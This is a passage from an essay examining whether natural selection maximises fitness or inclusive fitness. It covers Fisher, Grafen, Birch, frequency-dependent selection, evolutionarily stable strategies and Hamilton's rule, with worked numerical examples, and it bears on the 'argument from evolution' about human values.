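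Wright and Fisher agreed that such fluctuations happen. According to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011), their main dispute was over how much the fluctuations matter in adaptive evolution, and it lay behind much of their sometimes bitter misreading of each other's work. Wright thought they mattered a great deal, because a small group that drifts across a valley of low fitness can then climb a higher peak that it could not have reached by selection alone. If he was right, populations sometimes reach higher mean fitness because chance overrode selection for a while, which would be odd if the objective of selection were to maximise mean fitness.

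### Four things "maximise" could mean

Birch sorts the possible claims in two ways. Each claim is about either a population's mean fitness or whether individual organisms do as well as they can, and about either where evolution stops or the direction in which it moves. This gives four principles, which he labels MAX-A to MAX-D.

| Principle | What it claims | Birch's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| MAX-A: mean fitness, at equilibrium | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | True in simple one-gene models; extremely doubtful with several genes |
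| MAX-B: mean fitness, direction | Selection reliably moves a population towards higher mean fitness | Fails in the same models, and Fisher's theorem doesn't rescue it |
| MAX-C: individual fitness, at equilibrium | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the fittest phenotype available to it | Defensible for the long run, with extra assumptions about mutation and the environment |
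| MAX-D: individual fitness, direction | Selection reliably moves a population towards that state | Theory leaves it open, so it is a matter for evidence |

None of the four implies another. The sickle-cell equilibrium counts as stable under MAX-A but not under MAX-C, because most of the population lacks the fittest phenotype.

The main attempt to save MAX-C distinguishes short-term equilibria from long-term ones. In 1996 Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that halts several times before the end of the line. Each temporary stop depends on genetic details, such as the lack of an allele that protects against malaria without causing disease in people who carry two copies. If a mutation produced such an allele, it would spread and the population would move on. At the final stop, no available mutant phenotype could do better.

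Birch accepts this as support for a long-run version of MAX-C, but points out that suitable mutations have to arise and conditions have to stay the same for long enough. The population geneticists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman similarly expect a population in a newly colonised habitat to be near a short-term stop, not a long-term one. The argument also doesn't support MAX-D, since a final stop can exist without populations usually reaching it.

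It also attributes the result partly to mutation. If selection needs new alleles to get past a genetic barrier, selection alone doesn't have the tendency that MAX-C describes. In *Fitness maximization*, Birch is less critical of Grafen's separate attempt to link selection to optimal choice, but he still doubts that evolution reliably reaches the kind of equilibrium Grafen describes.

He concludes only that population genetics doesn't support the four principles as universal laws, not that all four are false. Plenty of traits do seem close to the best available. He suggests reasoning backwards from these: if a trait nearly maximises fitness, the unusual conditions that allow this probably held while it evolved. Biologists can test this inference against what they know about the species' genes and mating system. So a well-designed eye is evidence that selection maximised something in that case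 only.

Human brains are a harder case than eyes. Many genes affect behaviour, people reproduce sexually, and their living conditions have changed quickly in the last ten thousand years. Birch's analysis gives the least reason to expect a maximum in these circumstances. This doesn't prove that human wants are far from the best available, but we can't assume they were ever close.

### Grafen's defence

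Grafen thinks that population geneticists have undervalued Fisher's theorem because they expect it to explain the whole change in mean fitness. Fisher began his book by distinguishing natural selection from evolution, and Grafen argues that Fisher meant the theorem to leave out some of the change.

Grafen divides the change in mean fitness into three parts and asks which to attribute to selection. One part comes from changes in the fitness of the genotypes, for instance through crowding. He excludes it because it happens after selection has acted, and Darwin's central idea was that selection works without foresight.

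Grafen also argues, more surprisingly, that changes in mean fitness that come from dominance and epistasis shouldn't be attributed to selection. If the numbers 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 in the example with two mating systems were heights, and every genotype had the same fitness, selection would have no effect. Average height would still change in the next generation, by −0.004 under random mating and +0.010 under selfing, because mating reshuffles the alleles into different genotypes. These figures are very close to the "rest of the change" in the table above, so an effect of that size occurs without selection.

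The remaining part, Fisher's, is never negative, and is zero when there are no fitness differences. Grafen sees this as the mathematical form of Darwin's claim that selection is an improving process. He adds that changes in allele frequency take time and work, whereas a plant species can switch back and forth between selfing and outcrossing without harming its design.

Birch accepts the mathematics but disputes what it describes. Selection changes allele frequencies, which can change the alleles' average effects. In the sickle-cell case, the sickle allele is useful while it is rare, since nearly all of its carriers have one copy. As it spreads, more of them have two copies and its average effect gets worse. Selection caused that deterioration, so Birch thinks one can't call it "environment" and leave it out. He considers a weaker principle, that selection raises mean fitness as long as the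 genetic environment stays constant. But when average effects depend on allele frequency, selection itself changes that environment, so he finds the principle empty in exactly those cases.

The disagreement is partly about whether a process is responsible for the later effects of what it does. Grafen's height example gives a good reason to keep reshuffling separate, but it doesn't answer Birch's sickle-cell point, because in that case fitness differences change the average effects. Grafen would reply that this change still lies in the future when one measures selection. That is a reasonable rule for measuring selection at an instant, but a claim about maximising needs a prediction about where many such instants will lead, and the rule doesn't support one.

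Grafen separates the claim that selection improves fitness from the claim that organisms act as if maximising it, and defends only the first in his 2018 paper. He also doesn't share Price's wish for a fixed standard. A new competitor or a mutation in a pathogen changes what counts as good design, and he thinks biologists should accept this instead of looking for a simpler mathematical rule. He values the theorem most for its definition of fitness. In a species whose members live for several seasons, that definition determines how to weigh survival against having offspring now, by valuing individuals of each age according to their expected future reproduction.

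This supports step 1 of the argument from evolution less than it may seem to. If Grafen is right, selection has a well-defined direction at every moment, and biologists can measure its strength. That fits the idea of a selection criterion fairly well. But neither side of this dispute offers a quantity that grows over the generations. Yudkowsky's claim that selection optimised our ancestors for one thing alone can therefore be true only of differences in reproduction within each generation, under that generation's conditions. It can't mean that our ancestors' average fitness kept rising.

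## Selection when fitness depends on the rest of the population

In the two-gene example, mean fitness fell because sexual reproduction broke up good combinations of alleles. Mean fitness can also fall without sex if a plant's success depends on what its neighbours are like. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because a type's fitness depends on how common it and the other types are.

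### Plants that shade their neighbours

Suppose some of the plants in a field grow tall and shade the rest, and let x be their share of the field. A shader leaves 4 − 2x offspring on average, and any other plant leaves 3 − 2x. The 2x is there because everyone gets less light as shaders become more common. Whatever x is, a shader leaves exactly one more offspring than a plant that doesn't shade, so shaders always gain share. Mean fitness is

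x(4 − 2x) + (1 − x)(3 − 2x) = 3 − x,

which falls from 3 to 2 as shaders take over.

If the shaders' share x starts at 0.1, shaders have a fitness of 3.8, the others have 2.8, and the mean is 2.9. In the next generation, the shaders' share is 0.1 × 3.8 / 2.9, or about 0.131, and mean fitness falls to 2.869. The same calculation gives the values for later generations.

| Generation | Share of shaders | Fitness of shaders | Fitness of others | Mean fitness |
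|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 3.80 | 2.80 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 13.1% | 3.74 | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| 5 | 35.7% | 3.29 | 2.29 | 2.64 |
| 10 | 82.5% | 2.35 | 1.35 | 2.18 |
| 15 | 99.1% | 2.02 | 1.02 | 2.01 |

Selection lowers mean fitness in every generation here, and the example has no sex, mutation, drift or change in the weather that could explain the decline. Fisher's theorem still holds. In the first generation, the shaders' advantage adds 0.031 to mean fitness, and the lost light subtracts 0.062. No plant can escape by itself, because a plant that stopped shading in a fully shaded field would leave one offspring instead of two.

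Futuyma and Kirkpatrick's textbook *Evolution* has a more realistic version. In a population of bushes that produces a lot of fruit, some evolve trunks. These new trees shade their neighbours, which weaken and die, leaving the trees more water and nutrients. But a trunk takes energy to build and maintain. Once the whole population consists of trees, they shade each other and have less energy for fruit, so they leave fewer offspring than the bushes did.

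Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, work out a general condition for this. In the simplest case, an allele changes its carrier's number of offspring by a and the total for other individuals by b, and those others are no more likely than anyone else to carry it. The allele spreads if a is positive, but it raises the population's average only if a + b is positive. So selection lowers the average when an allele benefits its carrier but harms others more, as in the field, where a is 1 and b is −2. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, claims more broadly that selection of this kind typically doesn't maximise mean fitness, and thinks it implausible that it maximises anything closely related to fitness.

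The amount of shading in the field still rises steadily. If we give every shader a score of 1 and every other plant a score of 0, the average score goes up each generation. A fall in mean fitness therefore doesn't show that selection has no fixed direction. Showing that would require a case where no way of scoring the organisms makes the average rise each generation.

### Types that displace one another in a circle

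Suppose type A displaces type B, B displaces C, and C displaces A. No score, whether it measures fitness, complexity or anything else, can go up with every replacement, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

A population can return to its starting point even though each winning type is fitter than the one it displaces. For example, a population of Cs might give way to Bs, then to As, then to Cs again, with each newcomer having a 10% advantage over the type it replaces. Multiplying the three advantages gives 1.1³, or about 1.33. By that measure the population has become a third fitter, although it is the same population as at the start.

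Some strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* compete in a cycle. Toxin producers carry genes for a poison called a colicin and for a protein that makes them immune to it. A few of them burst and release the poison, which kills sensitive bacteria. Resistant bacteria survive because mutations have altered the membrane proteins that let the poison in. Those proteins also help take in nutrients, so resistant bacteria grow more slowly than sensitive ones. They still outgrow the producers, which are slowed even more by carrying the toxin genes.

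Researchers at Stanford and Yale tested what happens when all three strains live together, and published the results in 2002. They first measured pairs of strains over a day of growth. In liquid, the resistant strain managed only 59% as many doublings as the sensitive one, but 1.9 times as many as the producer. They then put the three strains in different surroundings:

- In flasks of shaken liquid, every cell could meet every other.
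- On plates of solid food, cells mostly affected their neighbours. Each day the researchers pressed the plate onto sterile velvet and pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which copied the pattern of patches.
- On a further set of plates, they did the same but pressed each plate down several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern.

The experiment ran for a week, or about 66 bacterial generations, with three copies of each setup. On the undisturbed plates, all three strains stayed common. Photographs showed resistant patches advancing on producers, and producers advancing on sensitive patches. They couldn't show sensitive patches advancing on resistant ones because the two look alike, but the sensitive strain's numbers didn't steadily fall, which suggests that it was gaining ground somewhere. In the flasks and on the scrambled plates, the sensitive strain and the producers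 both fell below detectable levels, and only the resistant strain remained.

The resistant strain survived even though the sensitive strain outgrows it. The producers killed the sensitive strain, and then the resistant strain outgrew the producers. Without producers, the sensitive strain would presumably have won. So the outcome depended on which strains were present and how they were mixed, and ranking the strains from worst to best can't explain it.

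The researchers stopped after a week because new resistant mutants had begun to arise from the sensitive strain. The evidence that the three types can coexist for much longer comes from their computer simulation, in which they often did so for at least 10,000 turnovers of the grid if cells interacted only with their neighbours. Kirkup and Riley studied the intestines of living mice and argued in *Antibiotic-mediated antagonism leads to a bacterial game of rock–paper–scissors in vivo* that a similar dynamic occurs there. According to The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors*, others were not yet convinced.

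In cycles of this kind, a type can also benefit from displacing its victim more slowly. If a variant of Rock displaces Scissors faster, there are fewer Scissors and so more Paper, which displaces Rock. The faster variant can therefore leave Rock rarer and closer to extinction. But *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community* points out that the traits that make the variant faster may also help it compete against ordinary Rock. Selection then favours the faster variant, even though restraint would have kept Rock more abundant. Restraint is more likely to evolve where offspring stay close to their parents, as they did on the undisturbed plates.

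### Invasion fitness and evolutionarily stable strategies

Biologists who study such cases usually ask whether a few individuals of a new type could spread in the current population, rather than which type is fittest. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011), in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, define the environment as anything outside an individual that influences its births, its deaths and its own effects on its surroundings. That includes other members of its species. The invasion fitness of a type is its long-run average growth rate while it is rare, in the environment that the common type creates. At that stage, the newcomers are too few to change the environment much. They can spread if their invasion fitness is positive, although they may still die out by chance, and they disappear if it is negative.

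A common type has an invasion fitness of zero in its own environment, because otherwise it would overrun the earth or die out. Price made the same point about whole species.

In the field of plants, suppose that crowding cuts every plant's reproduction by the same factor, so that the common type just replaces itself. In a field without shade, a rare shader leaves 4 offspring for every 3 that each other plant leaves, so its invasion fitness is ln(4/3), or about 0.29 per generation. In a fully shaded field, a rare plant that doesn't shade leaves 1 offspring for every 2 that each shader leaves, so its invasion fitness is ln(1/2), or about −0.69. Shaders can therefore invade a field without shade, and no other type in this example can invade a field of shaders.

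That makes shading an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly the whole population follows it. In principle, biologists can find an ESS by working out which type does best in each possible environment and which environment each type creates when it is common, then looking for a type that does best in the environment it creates.

An ESS can resist every invader even if evolution never reaches it from any other state, so Gyllenberg and colleagues prefer to read the middle letter as "steady" rather than "stable". An ESS also need not be good for the population. Before we added crowding, the fully shaded field had a mean fitness of 2, while the unshaded field it replaced had a mean fitness of 3. Some systems have no ESS made up of a single type. In an ideal game of rock–paper–scissors, a population of any one type can be invaded by the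 type that beats it.

### When selection does have a score to climb

Sometimes a fixed score does exist. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, established exactly when. They say that a model has an optimisation principle if there is a score for types such that evolution always maximises it, whichever types happen to be available. Their result mostly leaves aside genetic obstacles like the one in the sickle-cell case. Let ρ(X, E) be the growth rate of type X in environment E. The score exists if and only if we can find one number ψ(X) for every type and one number φ(E) for every environment so that

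sign of ρ(X, E) = sign of [ψ(X) + φ(E)].

Roughly, ψ(X) is how well the type copes, φ(E) is how good the environment is, and the type's population grows when their sum is positive.

This produces a score because every successful invader has a higher ψ than the type it invades. When X is the common type, its growth rate is zero, so the environment E<sub>X</sub> that it creates must have φ(E<sub>X</sub>) = −ψ(X). A newcomer Y spreads in that environment if ψ(Y) + φ(E<sub>X</sub>) is positive, which means that ψ(Y) is greater than ψ(X). Conversely, if a model has a score that always rises, we can define the quality of each environment as minus the score of the type that created it, and the formula follows.

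One of their examples is a population of birds limited by nest sites. Each spring, the birds that survived the winter get sites at random, and those without a site drop out. Take 100 sites, a winter survival rate of one half for adults and young alike, and birds that each raise 3 young if they get a site. (Like Metz and colleagues, we can ignore sex here.) The population settles at 200 birds in spring, because half of them get a site, each of these becomes four birds by autumn, and half of those survive:

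0.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 1.

A mutant that raises 4 young has a growth factor of 0.5 × 5 × 0.5 = 1.25, so it spreads. When every bird is of this type, there are 250 in spring, only 40% get a site, and the growth factor is back to 0.4 × 5 × 0.5 = 1. A type that raises 5 young could then invade, and so on. The logarithm of the growth factor is ln(1 + young) + ln(chance of a site × 0.5). The first term depends on the type and the second on the environment, as the condition requires, so evolution in this model maximises the number of young a nesting bird raises.

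In the same model, evolution makes the environment steadily worse, since each successful type leaves its successors a smaller chance of a nest site. Metz and colleagues prove that evolution maximises a score on types exactly when it also minimises some measure of the environment's quality. They call this a pessimisation principle or, from the German word for impoverishment, a *Verelendungs* principle. For example, when bacteria or algae compete for a single scarce nutrient in a well-stirred tank and their numbers settle down, the type that can survive on the lowest concentration of the nutrient wins, and the concentration ends up at that level. Metz and colleagues cite early laboratory experiments that support this. The field of plants also fits, since the score there is shading, which reduces the light.

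The condition fails when environments differ in more than one way that matters. Gyllenberg and colleagues point out that gathering more food may do a forager little good if it also exposes it to predators. Bold foragers do better when food is scarce and predators are few, and cautious ones do better when food is plentiful and predators are many. When the foragers' own behaviour helps determine how much food and how many predators there are, neither type is necessarily better in every environment that can arise.

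Metz and colleagues turn this into a test that only needs a record of which types can invade which. If there is a score, a few Ys spread among Xs exactly when a few Xs would die out among Ys. And if Y can invade X and Z can invade Y, Z can also invade X. Rock–paper–scissors fails the second requirement. The well-mixed version of the bacteria simulation also fails the first. In the run that the researchers illustrate, producers die at a rate of 1/3, and sensitive cells die at a rate of 1/4 plus 3/4 of the share of the grid that producers occupy. Sensitive cells die faster only if producers occupy more than a ninth of the grid. Either type dies out when it is rare among the other, so which of them wins depends on which started out common.

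Metz and colleagues call this condition a rather special property, and think optimisation principles turn up so often in the literature because biologists, knowingly or not, build models that have them. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) cite several works showing that evolution only rarely optimises. But Gyllenberg and colleagues grant that optimisation models seem to work rather well in practice, and describe that literature as more imprecise than wrong. These judgements are compatible, because traits differ in how much their effects on fitness depend on other individuals. A bird's bones must carry its weight however other birds' bones are built, so a fixed score may describe selection on them well. Status and attractiveness to mates are probably much closer to shading, because one individual's gain is often another's loss. The argument from evolution is about what humans want, and humans are a very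 social species, so the cases it depends on are among those where a fixed score is least likely to apply.

Even where evolution maximises some quantity, that quantity differs from one species to another. If crowding raises everyone's death rate by the same amount, evolution maximises the population's growth rate. If crowding only harms the young, evolution maximises the lifetime number of offspring, at least for traits that matter after that stage. The two quantities can favour different bodies and lifespans. A companion paper, *Even in the odd cases when evolution optimizes* (2008), shows that details of how a population is regulated can affect the outcome even when an optimisation principle holds.

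### Evolution to extinction

A rising score does not guarantee that the population survives. Suppose poor soil cuts every plant's fitness to 40% of its previous value. Shaders now leave 0.4 × (4 − 2x) offspring and the others 0.4 × (3 − 2x). The ratio between them is unchanged, so the shaders' share rises exactly as in the table. But mean fitness is now 0.4 × (3 − x), which falls from 1.2 when no plant shades to 0.8 when all do, too low to sustain the population.

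A field that starts with 1,000 plants, a tenth of them shaders, grows at first. It reaches almost 2,000 plants by generation 7, when shaders pass half of the population and mean fitness drops below 1. It falls back to about 1,000 by generation 13 and to a single plant around generation 45. Without shaders, the same field would have grown by 20% in every generation, so selection caused the extinction, although poor soil made the field vulnerable to it.

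Selection can drive a population extinct, which biologists call selection-driven extinction or evolutionary suicide. Lehmann and Rousset trace it to the same kind of selfish allele that lowers average fecundity. Metz and colleagues also mention that the type with the highest score may be unable to sustain a population, in which case selection would lead towards extinction.

The example assumes that shade depends on the share of shaders, not on the number of plants. As real trees die, the survivors stand further apart and get more light, so the decline may stop well before extinction. This kind of effect often protects real populations. A selfish trait kills off a population only if its harm does not ease enough as numbers fall. The calculation above shows that such extinctions are possible, but not how often they occur.

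As with types A and B, you couldn't see the decline from the shares alone. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues note in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* that many standard models can't show it, because they assign relative fitnesses and set the population's size separately.

### Fitness in the current environment

One can reply that selection always favours fitness in the current environment, and that only the environment changes. In every generation, shaders had a higher fitness than the plants around them, and each type in the circle displaced another because it reproduced faster in the environment it met. Sotala's critics offered this defence for the peppered moths, and invasion fitness is a precise version of it.

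The reply is right about what selection favours at a given moment, and it is useful, because it predicts who will spread. (The prediction is only a tendency. Smith and colleagues give the chance that a rare mutant with a small advantage s becomes established as about 2s/σ², where σ² is the variance in its number of offspring. With an advantage of 5% and a variance of 1, that is one chance in ten. Doubling the variance halves it, although the expected number of offspring is the same.)

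When fitness depends on the rest of the population, it is a different kind of objective from a score. It is more like the rule "winner stays on" at a table-tennis club. The same rule applies after every match, but the player at the table when the club closes may not be the best in the room. There may not even be a best player if, for example, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

For the same reason, fitness in the current environment can't rank end states. Once its numbers have settled, every common type has an invasion fitness of zero in the environment it creates, so it is zero in both the shaded and the unshaded field. Shaders invade the unshaded field and non-shaders don't invade the shaded one, but we can't conclude that the shaded field is the better result in terms of fitness, because fitness compares types within one environment and the two fields are different environments.

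We could choose one environment and measure every type in it. For the plants, this gives a consistent ranking of types, since shaders do better in both full sun and full shade, but it doesn't rank the fields. For the bacteria, the ranking depends on the environment we choose. The sensitive strain is best where there is no toxin and worst where there is a lot of it, and nothing in selection itself makes either environment the standard. Gyllenberg and colleagues say that a model in which evolution always maximises one function provides an "absolute measure of fitness", which we lack in these cases.

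Another way to keep an objective is to construct one mathematically. For a single trait that changes by small steps, Lehmann and Rousset build a function whose slope at each point matches the direction of selection, so the population moves uphill on it. If individuals don't affect one another, the function is the logarithm of the number of offspring. If they do, it may have no clear meaning. In a model of self-sacrifice, the function combines two logarithms that have no clear biological interpretation, and Lehmann and Rousset call the idea of individuals as maximisers formally correct there but unattractive. The method is also less general when several traits evolve together, because they can then evolve in cycles.

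The philosopher Samir Okasha separates the products of selection from the process in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Wilson's review, Okasha thinks it is often reasonable to treat an evolved organism as if it had a goal. A cactus, for example, can be treated as trying to survive, with its spines as a means. But he thinks treating selection itself as an agent with a goal often leads to confusion, and he finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximises fitness. An ESS illustrates the distinction, because each shader is doing as well as it can given what the others do, but the field as a whole has ended up with less than it started with.

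Yudkowsky's "one thing" can still be a single rule, to reproduce more than others in the population, and that rule does apply to humans. But which traits satisfy it depends on the rest of the population. A fixed loss function can rank any two networks, even from different training runs, although the ranking is less clear-cut when networks train against changing opponents. Selection's rule can rank two types that share a population, but we can't use it to measure how close humans, or any other species, have come to the best possible result, because for most of what makes humans social there may be no best possible result.

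## Whether organisms are selected to maximise inclusive fitness

The example of the shading plants left out kinship. Each shader took light from whatever plant stood next to it, and that plant was no more likely than any other to carry the shading allele. If its neighbours had been its sisters, it would often have taken light from plants with the same allele. Biologists use inclusive fitness to account for such cases, and it is the quantity in step 1 of the argument from evolution.

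### Hamilton's definition

Before the 1960s, nearly all mathematical models of selection allowed animals to make sacrifices for their offspring but not for anyone else. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, pointed out that little sets offspring apart from other relatives except how closely related they are to the parent. He measured this closeness by relatedness, or r, the expected share of a relative's genes that are copies of one's own through shared descent. It is 1/2 for offspring and full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

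Hamilton's definition of inclusive fitness starts with the number of adult offspring an individual produces. It removes everything due to the individual's social environment, whether help or harm, then adds the individual's own effects on others' reproduction, each multiplied by r.

Suppose two sister birds would each raise 3 young without help. One spends time feeding her sister's brood, so she raises 1 fewer of her own and her sister raises 3 more.

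| Way of counting | Helper | Her sister |
|---|---|---|
| Young raised | 2 | 6 |
| Hamilton's inclusive fitness | 2 + ½ × 3 = 3.5 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Own young plus half of the other's | 2 + ½ × 6 = 5 | 6 + ½ × 2 = 7 |

The bottom row shows a common misreading of inclusive fitness as a count of all one's relatives. It includes all six of the sister's young in the helper's total, although three of them would have existed anyway. It also counts the three extra young in full for both the sister and the helper. The helper comes out behind on this count and ahead on Hamilton's, and only Hamilton's predicts whether helping will spread. Biologists have had trouble with this too, as the title of Grafen's *How not to measure inclusive fitness* (1982) suggests.

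On Hamilton's definition, a man's ten nephews add to his inclusive fitness only if he helped them to exist or survive. Inclusive fitnesses also don't add up to a headcount. The sisters raised 8 young between them, but their inclusive fitnesses add up to 6.5. So the eight billion humans that Cannell counts as evolution's success aren't a measure of humanity's total inclusive fitness.

### Hamilton's rule

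Let c be the cost of an act to the individual that performs it and b the benefit to the recipient, both in offspring. According to Hamilton's rule, an allele for the act spreads if

rb > c.

For the sisters, ½ × 3 is 1.5, which is greater than 1, so helping spreads. Hamilton wrote that in the world of his model, nobody would give up their life for any single person, but everyone would do so to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins.

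Hamilton's rule also covers harm. A nestling that takes food from a full sibling increases its inclusive fitness if it can use at least half of what it takes, or at least a quarter if they are half-siblings.

Hamilton proved that in his model, a population's mean inclusive fitness always rises if individuals help their neighbours but never harm them. If they can do harm, allele frequencies still change in roughly the direction that raises the mean, but they may change too much and leave it lower. He also listed the model's artificial features: organisms reproduce once, selection is slow, and the effect of an act doesn't depend on the recipient's genotype or condition.

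The number of offspring may not rise even where mean inclusive fitness does. Suppose an allele makes an animal take resources from its half-siblings, so that it has 1 more offspring and they have 2 fewer in total. Half-siblings have a relatedness of ¼, so the animal's inclusive fitness changes by 1 − ¼ × 2 = +0.5. The allele therefore spreads, although each carrier lowers the population's total number of offspring by 1. Lehmann and Rousset prefer to call Hamilton's quantity "fecundity asif", because allele frequencies change *as if* carriers had that many offspring.

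### Grafen's optimisation programme

Hamilton's rule is about whether one allele spreads. Many biologists believe the broader claim that selection leads organisms to behave as if each were trying to maximise its inclusive fitness. Paternotte (2020) thinks this is probably the most widely believed maximisation claim in evolutionary theory.

Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, tried to justify this belief rigorously as part of his "formal Darwinism" project, which aims to connect the mathematics of changing gene frequencies with the mathematics of design. In one half of his argument, he models a population in which individuals affect one another's reproduction and uses the Price equation to track its allele frequencies.

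The other half is an optimisation programme, meaning a precisely stated problem for an imaginary decision-maker. The decision-maker has some information about its situation and chooses from a set of feasible strategies. A strategy is a full plan for what to do given each piece of information, such as "feed your sister's young if food is plentiful". The decision-maker chooses the strategy that maximises the expected effect of its behaviour on its inclusive fitness, relative to the population's average fitness.

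Grafen then proved four links between the two halves. Three of them go from behaviour to genes.

| If individuals | then allele frequencies |
|---|---|
| all solve the programme | have no expected change, and no feasible mutant would spread |
| all do equally well, but less well than they could | have no expected change, but some feasible mutant would spread |
| differ in how well they do | change on average in line with their covariance with inclusive fitness |

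The remaining link goes from genes to behaviour. If no allele frequency is expected to change and no feasible mutant would spread, every individual must be solving the optimisation programme. Grafen finds this link particularly interesting because behaviour that looks rational follows from purely genetic conditions.

All four links are conditional statements, and none of them implies that a population will reach the state in which everyone solves the programme. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, note that the links would still be true if genetic obstacles were everywhere. The sickle-cell case satisfies them, although most people at that equilibrium don't have the fittest genotype. The links also hold however few strategies are feasible. A biologist who assumes that animals are well designed is assuming that good variants arise and that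 genetics doesn't stop them from spreading, and the links support neither assumption.

In the sickle-cell case, people differ in fitness while no allele's frequency is changing, which seems to contradict the third row of the table. Okasha and Paternotte explain that Grafen avoids the contradiction by counting possible alleles as well as existing ones. Because people differ in fitness, some possible allele would change in frequency. They call this a rather devious way to connect selection with optimality.

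They suggest that the links are better used as axioms that anything called "fitness" must satisfy. The covariance link alone implies that any two candidates for fitness can differ only by a constant. That is an achievement, given how many definitions of fitness are in use, but it shows what selection acts on, not how far selection has progressed.

In *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, Birch and Okasha (2015) give a more favourable summary. They write that if a population evolves to a stable equilibrium, Grafen's results, taken at face value, imply that we should expect behaviour there to maximise inclusive fitness, though allele frequencies may instead cycle forever. In *Formalizing Darwinism and inclusive fitness theory*, Grafen attributes the view that selection maximises nothing to a misunderstanding of what fitness maximisation means, but he allows that substantive exceptions may turn up.

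### When costs and benefits don't add up

Grafen's proof assumes that the effects of social acts on an individual's reproduction simply add up. It also excludes frequency dependence and treats all individuals as facing the same set of problems on average. He acknowledges that additivity is not realistic in general.

His example comes from ants, bees and wasps, in which full sisters have a relatedness of 3/4 because their father has only one set of chromosomes to pass on. A female can have two daughters of her own or help her sister have four instead of two. If she helps, she gives up 2 daughters and gains 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so she seems to do better by having her own. But daughters found nests together. If four daughters have a 60% chance of succeeding and two have only a 10% chance, she gives up 0.1 nests by helping and gains 0.75 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.375, so she should help. The value of the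 third and fourth daughters depends on the first two being there.

A small game shows what this does to Hamilton's rule. Asexual organisms live in pairs. Half of the time, an organism's partner is a copy that behaves in the same way, and otherwise it is a random member of the population, so r is 1/2. Each organism has 10 offspring if neither helps. Helping reduces an organism's own offspring by 4 and gives its partner 4 more. If both help, each also gets a bonus of 3.

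| Offspring of an organism that | Partner helps | Partner doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| helps | 13 | 6 |
| doesn't help | 14 | 10 |

Helping spreads whenever more than one third of the population helps, although Hamilton's rule seems to imply that it never spreads, because the cost is 4 and, with a benefit of 4, rb is only 2. If q is the share of helpers, a helper's partner helps with probability ½ + ½q, so helpers have 6 + 7 × (½ + ½q) = 9.5 + 3.5q offspring on average. Other organisms' partners help with probability ½q, so they have 10 + 4 × ½q = 10 + 2q. Helpers therefore have more offspring when q is above one third.

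Birch and Okasha use cases of this sort to explain a bitter dispute. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson claimed that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds", and 137 biologists signed a reply the following year. Birch and Okasha think that the two sides meant different rules:

- The special rule takes b and c straight from the payoffs, as we just did, and it can fail when payoffs don't add up.
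- The general rule takes b and c from the straight-line formula that best predicts offspring from an organism's own behaviour and its partner's. It is always true.
- The approximate rule compares types that differ only slightly. It requires weak selection, and it is the version that theorists use most.

In the game, the general rule gives a benefit of 5 + q and a cost of 3 − q.

| Share of helpers | Benefit | Cost | r × benefit | Helping |
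|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 | 2.9 | 2.55 | declines |
| 33.3% | 5.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 | neither |
| 60% | 5.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 | spreads |

The general rule is correct in every row. But the "cost" of helping falls from 2.9 to 2.4, even though helping has the same effects on everyone. Birch and Okasha see this as a problem for the idea that organisms maximise inclusive fitness. An organism's inclusive fitness is supposed to depend only on its own actions, but with these numbers the same action contributes a different amount to it as other organisms change.

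Benjamin Allen, Nowak and Wilson raised a related objection in 2013, which Birch and Okasha also report. They constructed examples in which the general rule's b and c reflect only a correlation, so they can't be read as effects of the behaviour. Defenders of the general rule reply that it shows what otherwise very different models have in common. That may be a good reason to keep it, but a formula that unifies models after the fact doesn't provide a goal for organisms to pursue.

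### An act and an allele

The mismatch is sharper if the bonus for mutual help is 6 instead of 3, so that two helpers have 16 offspring each. In a population without helpers, an organism that maximises inclusive fitness in Hamilton's sense wouldn't help, because it would lose 4 offspring and its partner would gain 4, for a total of −4 + ½ × 4 = −2.

Now suppose that a few organisms carry an allele for helping. Half of them have a partner who also helps and so have 16 offspring, while the rest have 6. Carriers therefore average 11 offspring, while the other organisms have 10, so the allele spreads until every organism helps.

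The two calculations differ because the organism considered a change in its own behaviour alone. An allele that changes one organism's behaviour also changes its partner's whenever the partner carries a copy. This affects the result when there is a bonus, but not when payoffs are additive. Lehmann and Rousset raise the same point against Grafen's proof, which tests a mutant by switching the strategy of a single individual. They argue that a change in one copy of a gene should also change related copies with a probability equal to their relatedness. They found no satisfying proof in his paper even for additive payoffs.

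Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*, address the same question for symmetric two-player games and note that Hamilton's original work assumed additive costs (c) and benefits (b). What an organism in such a game appears to want depends on how one defines b and c in its goal.

### Small steps

Non-additive payoffs cause less trouble if evolution proceeds by small changes, which is where the approximate rule applies. Lehmann and Rousset's model of self-sacrifice shows what remains of the maximising picture there. An individual gives up its life for its neighbour with probability z, and if it survives, it benefits from its neighbour's probability of sacrifice, z′. Its number of offspring is proportional to

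(1 − z)(1 + az′),

where a is the strength of the benefit. Take a = 5 and a relatedness of 1/2.

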